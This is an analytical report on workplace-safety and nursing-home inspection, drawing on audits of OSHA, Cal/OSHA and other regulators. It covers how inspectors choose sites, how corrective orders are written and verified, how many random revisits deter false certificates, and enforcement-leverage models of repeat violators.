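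The same failure occurs outside workplace safety, even where there are few sites to inspect. FreightWaves' *Ontario's driver training system riddled with oversight failures, audit says* describes a May 2026 report by the province's auditor general on truck-driving schools. The responsible ministry had never inspected 54 of the 216 schools registered in March 2025. It aimed to reinspect each school after five years, but had not done so for more than half of the schools that were due.

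The auditors sent people posing as students to six schools. One school gave them 59.5 hours of training and another gave them 81, although the legal minimum is 103.5. Some students never learned to turn left at a major intersection or to make an emergency stop.

After the audit, the responsible minister promised to have every school inspected within six weeks, and inspectors had visited 14 by 13 May. If the ministry can keep that promise, it could have inspected the 54 schools years earlier by giving them priority, although its inspectors might have had to drop other work. The ministries for colleges and for transport each held information about the schools but did not routinely share their inspection results. Sharing them would have been simpler and would also have helped.

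### Complaints and local priorities

OSHA's offices give first priority to deaths, formal complaints, referrals and other urgent dangers. Planned inspections get the remaining time. In 2010–11, the injury-rate programme shared that time with 13 national programmes on particular hazards or industries and about 140 regional and local ones. Augusta's officials said their completion rate was high because workers in the area rarely file complaints. Houston South gave other programmes higher priority than the injury-rate programme.

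A regulator can tell whether reactive work is the cause by checking whether planned visits drop in the offices and months with the most complaints. If planned visits are low everywhere, the cause is something else.

Inspectorates can respond to complaints and still do their planned work. The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Occupational Health and Safety Program, 2026* (2026) covers the programme for federally regulated employers, such as banks, airlines and trucking companies. The programme aims to devote 60% of its activities to prevention, and it exceeded that target in every year from 2016–17 to 2023–24 except the first pandemic year, when the share fell to 52%. It also aimed to direct 80% of this preventive work to the sectors it had chosen as priorities, but from 2019–20 it fell short every year until 2023–24.

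Protecting planned visits in this way may slow the handling of complaints. The Canadian programme also aims to resolve 70% of complaints within 120 days. According to the evaluation's data, it managed only 28% in 2016–17 and did not reach 70% until 2023–24. The programme's managers dispute this, saying they consistently meet the standard. The evaluators attribute the delays to staff shortages, complex cases and reliance on outside reports, so the focus on prevention is at most part of the explanation. Still, when a regulator reserves time for planned inspections, it has less time for complaints, some of which concern immediate danger.

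### Too few inspectors

Canada's federal programme has about 90 officers for 19,600 employers with 1.4 million employees. The number of employees rose by about 15% between 2016 and 2023, while the programme's total staff grew by about 10%, from 207 to 228 full-time posts. Of the 29 people the evaluators interviewed, 26 described constraints on inspections, including too few officers, inadequate training and long journeys to remote sites. Some offices cover several provinces and territories.

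The number of officers is only part of the problem, because each one spends limited time on proactive inspections. In 2023–24 these inspections took 28,090 hours, or about 312 hours per officer, which is roughly eight working weeks. Officers also investigate accidents and complaints. High turnover further reduces the time for inspections, because the programme takes experienced officers off them to train new ones. Hiring more people can therefore reduce the number of inspections at first, and keeping current officers may add more visits than recruiting.

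If staffing is the main cause, every office will fall short, including those with few complaints, and the number of overdue visits will grow each year. Adding staff is expensive but can be worth the money. An inspection costs about $3,400 according to the lottery study, so visiting the 6,842 listed sites that OSHA missed in 2010–11 would have cost about $23 million. By the study's more cautious estimate, an inspection's benefits were more than 12 times its cost to OSHA, though visits further down the list would probably bring smaller benefits.

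### Targets that reward quick visits

An agency that judges its inspectors by the number of visits gives them a reason to choose easy ones. Suppose an inspector for the regulator with 1,000 workplaces has 40 hours. She can visit eight low-risk shops for five hours each or spend the whole week at one high-risk factory. She meets her target sooner by choosing the shops, but by the figures used earlier, those eight visits prevent 0.08 serious injuries, while the factory visit prevents 0.2.

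The evidence that this happens is indirect. The 2012 auditors found that OSHA knew little about the programme's results beyond numbers of inspections and citations, but they did not show that this changed which sites inspectors chose. In Canada, interviewees described inspections that emphasised minor issues over serious hazards, but they linked this to poor training and differing interpretations of the rules, not to visit targets.

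A regulator can look for the problem in its own records. If the number of visits rises while the average length of a visit and the share at high-risk sites both fall, inspectors are probably choosing quick visits. The regulator can then give more credit for a long inspection of a complex site, but inspectors will argue over how much more.

The auditors' own recommendations also carry this risk. OIG called for a minimum number of inspections on each of OSHA's lists, which could encourage offices to start with the smallest and nearest sites. For OSHA's warehouse programme, OIG also asked for goals that demonstrate outcomes. Such goals are a better safeguard if OSHA can measure the outcomes.

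### Legal limits on selection

Some sites go uninspected because the law bars inspectors from selecting them. A condition on OSHA's funding, for example, bars it from selecting most very small employers in low-injury industries. OIG's September 2026 alert concerned visits that OSHA may have made despite this ban, so it is evidence that the limit exists, but not that it keeps inspectors away from dangerous sites. The barred visits are by definition in safer industries, and most would probably prevent little harm.

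Limits on the data an agency may use can matter more than limits on the sites it may enter. OSHA needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget to conduct its injury survey. In 2009 the office approved the survey on the condition that OSHA not use data from sites with fewer than 40 employees for enforcement. In 2010 it lowered the threshold to 20. OSHA had already collected some data from smaller sites but could not use it to choose which sites to inspect.

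Federal rules also exempt most employers with ten or fewer workers from keeping injury logs, so OSHA has no injury rates for most of them. Officials in one OSHA region told the auditors that employers this small accounted for 70% of workplace deaths in their area. They added that these employers seldom seek OSHA's help or belong to associations that offer safety advice.

When deaths and severe injuries are concentrated in a group that the regulator is not allowed to select for inspection, the regulator has a case for changing the law. Changing the law takes years, and small employers would have to bear the paperwork and inspections. In the meantime, the regulator can offer them free advice and use the exceptions the law allows. OSHA would also have to record those exceptions properly, and OIG doubts that OSHA has the controls to do so.

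### Would a different visit have done more good?

Leaving a high-risk site uninspected is a fault only if a visit there would have averted more harm than the visit inspectors made instead. The auditors' strongest examples do not show this. The auditors identified eight targeted sites that OSHA had not inspected and that reported a death or catastrophe during the audited period. At one, a Tyson Foods plant, a chlorine gas release exposed 173 employees. Meanwhile, OSHA inspected 186 sites with lower injury rates than any of the eight.

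But the auditors picked out those eight sites after the accidents. Beforehand, OSHA had no way of knowing which of the 6,842 unvisited sites to choose. Suppose a visit cuts the chance of such an accident by 10%. Visiting all 6,842 sites would then have prevented 0.8 of the eight accidents on average, and fewer if some happened before an inspector could have arrived. The main reason to make those visits is the many ordinary injuries they would have prevented.

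A comparison of OSHA's primary list, which held the sites with the highest injury rates, and its secondary list is better evidence.

| | Primary list | Secondary list |
|---|---|---|
| Average DART rate of targeted sites | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| Average days-away rate (cases per 100 workers) | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Average days away per case | 27 | 30 |
| Share of sites that OSHA inspected | 33% | 11% |

About 490 of OSHA's 1,813 visits went to sites on the secondary list, while roughly 2,700 sites on the primary list received none. Each office worked only on its own sites, so a productive office could reach its secondary list before another had started its primary one. If every site had 100 workers and a visit prevented 9% of the following year's DART cases, moving the 490 visits to the primary list would have prevented about 170 more cases.

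The loss is real, but the DART rate overstates it. Sites on the primary list had about 50% more cases per worker, but their injured workers returned sooner. Multiplying the days-away rate by the days per case gives about 159 lost days per 100 workers on the primary list and 120 on the secondary list, a difference of about a third. The auditors recommended that OSHA use these data to improve its choice of sites. OSHA replied that it had no evidence that more data would help. The lottery study later provided evidence that more years of injury data would help, but not that data on the length of absences would.

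Even after such a change, OSHA would not have reached most of the dangerous sites, because its 1,813 visits could have covered less than half of the roughly 4,000 sites on the primary list. The auditors' figure of 84% therefore reflects both a shortage of visits and poor use of the visits OSHA made, and the agency controlled only the second.

The same test applies to complaints. In the example with 1,000 workplaces, a planned visit to a high-risk site prevents 0.2 serious injuries. Suppose a worker at a medium-risk site, where the regulator expects 0.5 injuries a year, complains about a press with no guard. A visit to that site does more good than the planned one only if it prevents more than 40% of the site's injuries. It might if the press causes most of them, but a complaint about dirty toilets almost certainly would not justify giving up the planned visit.

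Nobody knows how Houston South's choices would fare in such a comparison. OSHA officials said that inspections under the injury-rate programme averaged 4.7 citations, against 2.8 under the agency's other targeting programmes. This suggests that offices that neglected the programme found fewer violations than they could have. However, only about 6% of the programme's citations were for hazards likely to cause serious injury or death, and one visit that stops a trench from collapsing may do more good than several that correct minor faults.

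A regulator could find out by recording each planned visit it postpones and the work its inspectors do instead. If it chose at random which visits to postpone, it could also estimate how much harm those visits would have prevented and compare that with what its inspectors achieved in the time.

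## Issuing corrective orders and verifying them

After an inspector finds a fault, the regulator must write an order and later decide whether the firm's proof of correction is good enough to close the case. US auditors who reviewed closed cases found many with no such proof, often because nobody had told the firm clearly what to send.

### Writing an order that an inspector can check

Suppose OSHA had sent the stamping shop this order: "Ensure that machinery is adequately guarded as soon as practicable." The manager could fit a guard to one press, leave the next one open and honestly report that he had complied. An inspector who returned a year later would struggle to prove him wrong, because the order does not specify a machine, a standard or a date.

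A checkable order sets out the fault, the required result, the protection workers get in the meantime, the deadline and the evidence due. For the stamping shop, it might read:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Fault | On 2 March, press 4 was running without a guard, and the operator could reach the die as it closed. |
| Required result | Nobody can reach the die of press 4 while it can close, whatever job the press is running. |
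| Interim protection | Press 4 stays switched off and locked until the guard is in place. |
| Deadline | Lock the press on the day this order arrives. Fit the guard by 12 June. |
| Evidence due | By 12 June, send the receipt, dated photographs of the guard from the front and both sides with the press number visible, and a signed record of an attempt to reach the die with a rod while the power was off. |

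An order that states the required result leaves the method to the manager, who knows the machine better than the inspector does. The manager might choose a fixed barrier or a sensor that stops the press. An order for a particular model of guard would be easier to check, but the shop could fit that model and still leave a gap at the side.

The deputy chief of enforcement at Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, told state auditors that the agency cannot prescribe how an employer corrects a violation (California State Auditor, *The Division of Occupational Safety and Health*, 2025). The employer explains what it did, and Cal/OSHA's staff decide whether the correction is sufficient.

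If an order is vague about the result it requires, a firm can correct the wrong thing. The 2017 audit by the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General describes a copper company where a cutting shear cut off the tips of an employee's middle and index fingers. The company knew of the danger, but it trained employees to work beside the exposed blade instead of fixing the shear. It could have presented that training as compliance with an order to "take measures against amputation", but not with an order to make the blade impossible to reach.

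After an accident, the order should also address the cause. In one death that the California auditors reviewed, a sloping surface may have helped a stack of materials tip over and crush a worker. The file contained no evidence that the employer had done anything about the slope. Cal/OSHA's leaders replied that they have limited time to investigate causes and no jurisdiction over some of them, such as corporate culture. That is a fair point about culture, but an inspector can describe a slope in an order if the slope breaks a rule.

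### Protecting workers before the deadline

Interim protection matters most when orders are slow to arrive. When employers did not fix a hazard at once, correction took an average of 86 days from inspection, and OSHA took an average of 81 of those days to issue the citation. If an unguarded press causes one serious injury a year, it would be expected to cause 0.22 serious injuries in 81 days.

OSHA's competing figure of 48 working days is about 67 calendar days, so the two figures differ by only two weeks. The two sides may also have counted different citations, since the auditors left out hazards that employers fixed immediately. Even 67 days is a long time for employees to work at an unguarded press.

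The auditors recommended that OSHA consider separate time limits for different types of citation. Some citations need laboratory results, and OSHA needs stronger evidence to prove that a violation was repeated or willful (deliberate, or plainly indifferent to safety). A citation for a missing guard needs neither. OSHA can work faster, since it took 50 days on average for citations that concerned only fall protection. But it does not let inspectors issue citations during an inspection, which rules out the simplest form of interim protection, an order to lock the unguarded press that day.

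The deadline also has to be realistic. If the regulator allows a week for a repair that needs a part that takes a month to arrive, the employer is more likely to do a poor repair or falsely certify that the work is done. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, an employer that considers the date unreasonable has 15 working days to contest it. For a slow correction, the regulator can set separate dates for steps such as ordering the part and fitting it, and ask for evidence at each.

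### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | A named person claims that the firm made the correction | Whether the claim is true |
| Receipts and photographs | The firm bought the guard, or the guard was in place at one moment | Whether workers use it, or whether it is still there |
| Test results | The hazard was within the limit where and when someone measured it | Conditions in other places or on other days |
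| Outside report | A person with the right skills examined the correction | Whether the firm influenced the findings, if it paid for them |
| Announced revisit | The correction exists and works when the firm is prepared | How the firm operates when it expects nobody |
| Unannounced revisit | How the firm operates on an ordinary day | Whether the correction lasts after the visit |
| Later outcomes | Whether people are still getting hurt | Whether the correction made the difference, if injuries are rare |

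The table lists evidence roughly from weakest to strongest, but the ranking depends on the hazard. An inspector can see a missing guard but not lead in the air. For the employer in the 2017 audit who sent no proof about lead, a laboratory result would have been more useful than a revisit without laboratory testing.

A self-certification can be very short. OSHA's sample letter, reproduced in FindLaw's *Sample Abatement–Certification Letter (Nonmandatory)*, has spaces for the citation number, the date of correction and the method, followed by a signed statement that the information is accurate. The regulator learns little about the press from this letter, but it gets the name of someone who will be accountable if the statement is false.

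Photographs are useful only if they show the fault. In one California case, a complaint alleged that a drinks manufacturer was running a machine with its guard doors open. The employer sent photographs, but some were taken from too far away to show the machine in detail. In another, a complaint alleged that outdoor drinking-water containers at chicken houses were full of dirt and bird droppings. The employer sent two pictures of what appeared to be indoor containers. Cal/OSHA closed both cases without a visit. An employer accused of not supplying gloves for concrete work sent better evidence. Its photographs, invoices and training materials together showed that it had bought the gloves and taught workers to handle concrete safely.

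A receipt can also document a different correction from the one required. OSHA cited a storage company for failing to train employees in special precautions and tools. The company certified that it had bought and begun using protective equipment for electrical hazards, and OSHA accepted the certification even though the citation was mainly about training.

Training is hard to prove because an attendance sheet shows who attended, but not whether they learned anything. The federal manual for nursing-home inspections also suggests interviewing more than one attendee, which takes longer but is harder to fake.

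If a revisit is announced, the stamping shop's manager can refit a guard the evening before and take it off after the inspector leaves. Even an unannounced revisit can be predictable. For serious deficiencies in nursing homes, CMS's *LTCSP Interim Revisit Instructions* require the revisit to take place between the last correction date in the home's plan and the 60th day after the original inspection. Inspectors have good reason to return quickly, but a later visit on an unpredictable date would better test whether the correction lasted.

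Outcomes matter most to the public, but they take time to appear and depend heavily on chance. The stamping shop had two serious injuries last year. If that is its true average and nothing changes, it still has about a 14% chance of going a year without one, so a single good year is weak evidence that the guard works.

Workers can easily provide further evidence of whether a hazard was corrected, because they see the press every day. When Cal/OSHA investigates a complaint by letter, it also writes to the complainant about the employer's response and invites them to object. If it hears nothing, it assumes that the employer corrected the hazard. This makes the worker responsible for checking, though they may fear losing their job, and it cannot work if the complaint was anonymous.

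### OSHA's rule on proof of abatement

OSHA's abatement verification rule, 29 CFR 1903.19, adopted in 1997, requires more evidence of correction for more severe violations. According to the Federal Register notice of the rule (1997), OSHA's earlier procedures for checking corrections were administrative and not part of its regulations, which many employers had not realised. In a 1991 report cited in OSHA's instructions for enforcing the rule, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, called for changes to confirm that employers correct serious hazards.

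| Violation | Proof the employer must send |
|---|---|
| Any violation that the employer corrects within 24 hours, if the inspector notes the correction in the citation | None |
| Less serious violations, and serious ones for which the citation asks for nothing more | A certificate |
| Willful and repeat violations, and serious ones for which the citation asks for documents | A certificate and documents such as photographs, receipts or training records |

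The certificate must give the date and method of each correction and state that the employer has informed the affected workers, according to J. J. Keller's *Abatement verification*, a reprint of the rule. Workers who have been informed can contradict a false certificate. For some violations, OSHA also requires a plan and progress reports.

Requiring less evidence for minor violations and for repairs an inspector has seen saves effort. An employer should not have to send a file of photographs to prove that it put up a missing poster, and an inspector who watched an electrician repair a socket does not need a letter confirming it. But even for the worst violations, the rule requires only documents from the employer, so OSHA has to decide separately whether to revisit.

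The system also depends on inspectors classifying violations correctly. The 2017 auditors reviewed 200 citations and, for 66 of them, found no evidence of the required search of the employer's history. In ten of those 66 cases, the employer had earlier violations. If any of the ten should have been repeat citations, OSHA asked for too little proof of correction.

Most of the discretion concerns serious violations, which made up 75% of those that employers corrected after the first 24 hours. For these, a signature is enough unless the citation requires more. California has a similar rule, and Cal/OSHA's policy does not specify how staff should decide when to require more. A regulator could remove much of this uncertainty by listing the hazards, such as unguarded machines and open trenches, for which it always requires photographs.

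The exemption for quick corrections can also hide gaps in verification. A federal review of Cal/OSHA in 2023 looked at cases in which employers had reportedly fixed the violation during the inspection. In 39% of them, the file did not record that the inspector had seen or verified the correction.

### The 2017 audit of OSHA's citations

The auditors found that OSHA had not ensured an adequate and timely correction for 28 of the 200 citations in their sample. This projects to an estimated 12,808 citations, or 16% of all citations from fiscal year 2015, with a 95% confidence range of about 13% to 19%. The estimate is higher than the sample's 14% because the auditors drew different numbers of citations from different regions.

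In seven of the 28 cases, the employer had not corrected the violation. In 12, the evidence was too weak to tell. In the other nine, the employer had made the correction, but an average of 53 days late. The seven known failures to correct are 3.5% of the full sample. If none of the 12 unproven corrections was real, the share would be 9.5%.

Those figures are based on OSHA's files, since the auditors did not inspect the machines. They would have counted a convincing photograph of a guard as adequate proof even if the employer had removed the guard the next day. The true failure rate could therefore be higher than 9.5%, or lower if most employers with weak files had made the corrections.

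Late corrections can be dangerous as well. At one construction company, workers spent about three months at risk from cement, brick and tools stored ten feet above the edge of an excavation. OSHA's managers monitored overdue corrections with weekly reports, but these covered only violations more than 60 days overdue, so they would have left out a typical late case in the sample, which was 53 days overdue. OSHA had also set no goals for its measures of abatement, except those for falls.

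OSHA disagreed with many of the conclusions and argued that the sample did not represent its inspections. The auditors replied that they had sampled citations, which is the right unit for estimating how many lack proof. The regional administrators agreed with the auditors' central finding but could not explain it. The agency accepted the recommendation to remind its staff which documents employers must send.

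### When the building site has closed

Construction made up 76 of the 200 citations. Employers corrected 27 of those within 24 hours, and OSHA closed 12 of the remaining 49 because the work at the site had ended. Those 12 were 16% of the construction citations (the match with the overall estimate is a coincidence) and almost a quarter of those still open after the first day.

Closing a worksite can remove a hazard such as an open trench, but the contractor may take the same untrained crew and faulty ladder to its next job. GAO described this problem in 1991. OSHA's manual partly addresses it by requiring employers to certify that they have corrected faults in equipment and training, even after a site closes. Another passage allows site closure to count as abatement when it removes the hazard, and the auditors found the guidance unclear. Some offices recorded such cases as "abatement completed"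 and others as "not completed – worksite changed".

The second label is more accurate, and a regulator needs it to know how many hazards may have moved elsewhere. Cal/OSHA's policy similarly blurs the difference by treating a violation at a temporary site as corrected once the work is finished. For two accidents that the California auditors reviewed, one at a tree-trimming site, the files recorded the fault as "corrected during inspection" but contained no certificate and no explanation of what was corrected.

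Following the contractor to its next site is difficult. OSHA officials said that small builders often change their name, dissolve the company or disappear, and that many on residential sites are inactive within a day or two of receiving a citation. One regional official added that OSHA must choose sites by neutral criteria, and that a contractor's earlier abatement is not a neutral criterion.

Random selection would probably answer that objection. A regulator could list every contractor whose order it closed because work at the site had ended, then visit a random sample of them at their current sites. The order could also require the contractor to report the address of its next job, along with proof that it has trained the crew. Neither measure would work for a company that has dissolved, so for short jobs the best time to verify a correction is while the inspector is still on site.

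### Nursing homes

In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the main public health insurance programmes, relies on state agencies to inspect nursing homes. Inspectors rate each deficiency from A to L by how much harm it could do and how widespread it is. The home then submits a correction plan, and the state agency must verify the correction before certifying that the home complies with federal requirements.

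The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) audited this process in nine states, using deficiencies found between 2012 and 2016, and summarised the results in *CMS Guidance to State Survey Agencies on Verifying Correction of Deficiencies* (2019). The auditors sampled 100 deficiencies in each state. Two states had verified corrections as required. The other seven lacked sufficient evidence that they had verified the correction of 326 of their 700 sampled deficiencies. The estimated share of deficiencies without sufficient evidence ranged from 5% in one of these states to 92% in another.

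Proof was much rarer for the less serious deficiencies. The seven states lacked it for 294 of 490 (60%), compared with 32 of the 210 more serious ones (15%). This is probably because state agencies must revisit a home to verify that it has corrected a more serious deficiency. For less serious ones, six of the seven states routinely accepted the home's correction plan as confirmation. But a plan can describe corrections the home only intends to make, and the CMS manual treats it only as the home's "allegation of compliance".

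Some of these less serious deficiencies could still hurt people. In one home, a nursing assistant had physically restrained a resident. The home's plan was to dismiss the assistant and retrain the staff. The state agency had no record that the home had done either.

CMS had contributed to the confusion. In 2013 it told the auditors that state agencies must gather enough information to support a finding that a home had corrected a deficiency. By 2018 it was telling them that a plan alone was enough for less serious deficiencies. The form homes used to submit their plans did not include a promise to carry them out or specify who should sign.

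The 326 cases can't all be counted as failures by the homes, because some of the missing proof may once have existed. Three states had trouble with the CMS computer system, which lost files or failed to upload them.

CMS accepted the recommendations in 2019 but took years to act on them. HHS OIG closed one of the six as implemented in August 2025 and the other five on 18 June 2026. Revised guidance on verifying corrections took effect on 26 June, according to CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026).

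Under guidance that CMS updated in April, state agencies may still review less serious corrections on paper when they don't need to observe anything on site. LAO's *Survey Tip of the Week* (2026), a trade association's note to nursing homes, explains that the home must now send evidence that it carried out its plan in full. This closes the gap in the guidance. The auditors would have to sample the states' files again to find out whether the states follow it.

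### Cases where proof was optional

California's auditors reviewed 11 complaint inspections that had led to citations and found that five lacked evidence that the employer had corrected every hazard. Eleven inspections are too few to estimate a statewide rate, and the auditors applied a stricter standard than California's rules do. In two of their published examples, the employers had signed certificates but sent no photographs or training records, which the rules for those violations did not automatically require. The federal review in 2023 found that 27% of Cal/OSHA's files did not adequately document that hazards had been corrected.

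Cal/OSHA handles most complaints without an inspection. It sends the employer a letter describing the alleged hazard and asks it to investigate, correct any fault and reply. Cal/OSHA handles 80% of cases this way, according to the trade newsletter Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*, which covered a legislative hearing on the audit. The auditors reviewed 24 of these cases and found that Cal/OSHA had closed 15 without clear evidence that the employer had dealt with every alleged hazard. In three of the 15, the employer had not replied.

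Federal OSHA's rapid response investigations of severe injuries are similar because the employer investigates. Department of Labor OIG's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (2018) covers 63 of these investigations. Every employer described the corrections it planned, but in 37 cases OSHA had no evidence that the employer had made them. OSHA closed one case, in which a falling scale broke both of a worker's ankles, a day after receiving the plan, and another, in which a worker lost a finger, the same day.

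The results fall into a rough pattern:

| Sample | Proof the regulator required | Share without adequate proof |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OSHA citations | A certificate, and documents for the worst violations | 9.5%, leaving out late corrections |
| 210 more serious nursing-home deficiencies | A revisit | 15% |
| 11 California inspections with citations | Usually a certificate, and documents for some violations | 45% |
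| 63 OSHA employer investigations | Documents that employers "should" send | 59% |
| 490 less serious nursing-home deficiencies | Unclear, and often only a plan | 60% |
| 24 California letter cases | Unclear | 63% |

Most files contained proof of correction where the rules clearly required it, but not where the rules were vague. The samples differ in too many other ways to prove that the rules caused this. Serious cases get more attention from officials anyway, and the nursing-home figures leave out the two states that verified corrections properly. Still, staff in several of these agencies cited vague guidance as a reason for the missing proof. OSHA officials told the auditors that their instructions used "should" instead of "shall", which left them unsure whether they had to obtain evidence. In California, managers disagreed about whether employers had to send documents.

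Clearer wording would not be enough for OSHA's employer investigations because, as the agency pointed out, employers must by law report a severe injury but have no duty to investigate it or prove that they have corrected anything. Without a corrective order, OSHA relies mainly on the threat of an inspection. Under Cal/OSHA's policy, staff are supposed to inspect if a reply is unsatisfactory, but they did not do so in any of the 24 cases. Managers blamed staff shortages, and almost a third of Cal/OSHA's posts were vacant in 2023–24.

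### Revisiting a random sample of closed orders

A second official can easily check a closed file for missing proof, but only a visit can reveal that the proof was false or that the correction did not last. If a regulator doesn't have the resources to revisit every site, it can revisit a random sample.

Suppose 5% of closed orders have failed, meaning that the fault is still there or has come back. The calculation used earlier for random inspections gives the number of revisits at which the chance of missing every failure drops below 5%:

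0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 5% of closed orders have failed, a regulator that revisits 59 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, provided that inspectors recognise a failure when they see it. If they find none, the regulator can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 5%. The number of revisits needed hardly depends on how many orders the regulator has closed. It would need 51 revisits for 200 closed orders and 59 for 80,000.

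This sample is good for detecting a problem but too small to measure it precisely. If inspectors find three failures in 59 visits, the best estimate of the failure rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. The regulator needs even more visits to learn whether photographs are better proof than certificates. If 15% of certified corrections and 5% of photographed ones have failed, it would have to revisit about 140 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

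An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 in the lottery study, so 59 revisits would cost around $200,000. Those revisits would equal 0.2% of the inspections OSHA made in 2025, but more than half of the 100 visits made each year by the regulator with 1,000 workplaces. That regulator could prevent about 12 serious injuries by using the 59 visits to inspect high-risk sites instead. As long as its procedures stay the same, a small regulator could make 20 revisits a year for three years and use cheaper file checks in between.

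Two of the audited agencies already had instructions to do something similar. OSHA's guidance on employer investigations advised its offices to choose closed cases at random and inspect the reported hazard, but the 2018 auditors found that OSHA had not monitored any. In California, state law requires Cal/OSHA to reinspect a random selection of at least 20% of inspections with serious violations that the employer did not correct during the visit. Cal/OSHA's data show 16 follow-up inspections in five years. That would be enough only if no more than 80 inspections had qualified, and the auditors thought hundreds probably had.

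District managers said they had to put new complaints and accidents first. That may be the right choice day to day, since a new complaint may concern an immediate danger. But over five years, this practice left Cal/OSHA with almost no independent evidence that its closed orders had made workplaces safer.

### How many revisits it takes to deter a false certificate

Finding failures and deterring them require different numbers of revisits. The earlier condition for compliance, *p* × *F* > *c*, also applies to false certificates if *p* is the chance of a revisit after the regulator closes the order. If a repair costs $20,000 and the penalty for falsely certifying it is $100,000, a firm that weighs only money makes the repair when

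*p* × $100,000 > $20,000, so *p* > 20%

The regulator must therefore revisit more than one in five such orders. With 1,000 closed orders, that is over 200 visits, more than three times the 59 needed to detect a 5% failure rate. Unlike the 59, the required number of visits here grows in proportion to the number of orders.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If inspectors spot only 80% of false certificates, the regulator must revisit more than 25% of the orders. If a firm caught lying must pay for the repair as well as the penalty, its total cost is $120,000 and the threshold falls to about 17%.

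California's 20% rule happens to match the threshold in this example, but the agency fell far short of it. If 400 inspections had qualified, its 16 follow-ups would have been a rate of 4%, and the penalty for a false certificate would have had to exceed $500,000 to deter an employer who stood to gain $20,000 by lying. The state's maximum fine for a willful or repeat violation is $158,727. At that maximum, the agency would have to revisit about 13% of such orders to deter the same lie.

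A regulator can make fewer revisits by concentrating them on expensive repairs. If the penalty is $100,000, deterring a firm from lying about a $500 guard takes a revisit rate of just over 0.5%, because the firm has so little to gain. For a $50,000 ventilation system the rate must be more than 50%, and it may be simpler to revisit every site. The regulator should not reveal which sites it has drawn, but it should tell firms how often it revisits, since an unknown risk may not deter them.

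Most firms do not need this much deterrence. In the 2017 audit, only seven of 200 citations were known to be uncorrected, although OSHA usually had no evidence beyond documents. Many employers would fix a dangerous machine whether or not an inspector returned. The calculation therefore gives the revisit rate needed to deter the firms most willing to lie, and a regulator that cannot identify those firms has to apply that rate to every order of the same cost.

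## Raising scrutiny of repeat violators and ending it

A regulator cannot tell in advance which firms will lie about a correction, but a firm's record gives some indication. A regulator can therefore set up tiers based on past violations as well as tiers based on risk scores. A firm caught in a serious violation moves to a stricter tier, with more inspections and larger fines, and returns to the ordinary tier once it shows that it complies. The rule for leaving the stricter tier affects the firm's behaviour as much as the fines do.

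### Harrington's two groups

Many firms comply even though inspections are rare and fines are small, which the formula *p* × *F* > *c* cannot explain. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, offered an explanation in which a firm's treatment depends on its record. The regulator sorts firms into two groups. These numbers are invented:

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
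|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection in each period | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine if the inspector finds a violation | None | 8 |
| What moves the firm to the other group | An inspection that finds a violation | An inspection that finds none |

Complying costs the firm 10 per period in either group. The firm's discount factor is 0.95, so it counts a cost of 1 next period as 0.95 today.

The fine in the strict group looks too small to matter. A violation there costs an expected 0.5 × 8 = 4, and without any prospect of release the fine would have to be 20 to match the cost of complying. But a firm that complies in the strict group also has a chance to leave it. To find out what that chance is worth, let *L* be all the firm's expected future costs, discounted to today, if it starts in the lenient group, and *S* the same total if it starts in the strict group. Suppose the firm violates in the lenient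 group and complies in the strict one:

*L* = 0.95 × (0.9 × *L* + 0.1 × *S*)

*S* = 10 + 0.95 × (0.5 × *L* + 0.5 × *S*)

In the lenient group, the firm pays nothing now and has a 10% chance of transfer to the strict group. In the strict group, it pays 10 and has a 50% chance of release. The solution is *L* ≈ 30.6 and *S* ≈ 46.8, so being in the lenient group is worth 16.1 to the firm.

Violating for one period in the strict group exposes the firm to the expected fine of 4 and loses it a 50% chance of release, worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 16.1 ≈ 7.7. The total of 11.7 is more than 10, so the firm complies. In the lenient group, a violation risks only 0.95 × 0.1 × 16.1 ≈ 1.5, so the firm violates.

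The firm leaves the strict group five times as fast as it leaves the lenient one, so it spends one sixth of its time there and complies one sixth of the time. The regulator's average inspection rate is also one sixth (5/6 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.5). If it inspected every firm at that rate and charged the same fine of 8, the expected fine for a violation would be about 1.3 and no such firm would comply. Economists call this difference in compliance "enforcement leverage."

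The regulator can get more compliance by making release harder, up to a point. Suppose it releases a firm after only some of its clean inspections:

| Chance that a clean inspection brings release | What the firm gains by complying in the strict group | Share of the time it complies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.7 | 17% |
| 50% | 10.2 | 29% |
| 40% | 9.7 | 0% |

At 50%, the firm stays in the strict group longer and complies throughout, but at 40%, release is so unlikely that the firm never complies and pays its fines instead.

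Even under the best of these rules, the firm violates most of the time, and it does so while in the group for firms with good records. A regulator that rarely inspects this group therefore learns little from the clean records in it.

### Assumptions and objections

The model assumes that the firm considers only money, knows the rules of both groups and can start or stop complying in any period. It also assumes that inspectors never make mistakes and that the regulator inspects the strict group as often as promised. An agency with as few follow-up inspections as Cal/OSHA would not meet that last condition.

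Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs. The results do not necessarily hold when costs are uncertain and the regulator cannot observe them. In the example, a firm with a compliance cost of 18 would never comply, even in the strict group, and a regulator that does not know firms' costs cannot tell whether its fine is large enough.

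Mistaken findings are a greater problem when firms can never leave a tier. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, describe a scheme by Greenberg that adds a permanent third group for habitual offenders. The scheme can greatly reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes record a violation at a firm that complied, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect them all in every period.

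Cason and Gangadharan also tested Harrington's model on 114 students, who played for money and chose whether to comply or violate. In one version, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the strict group was 150, so complying there was worthwhile only for the chance of release to the lenient group. The model predicts that everyone complies in the strict group and nobody does in the lenient one. The students complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient group.

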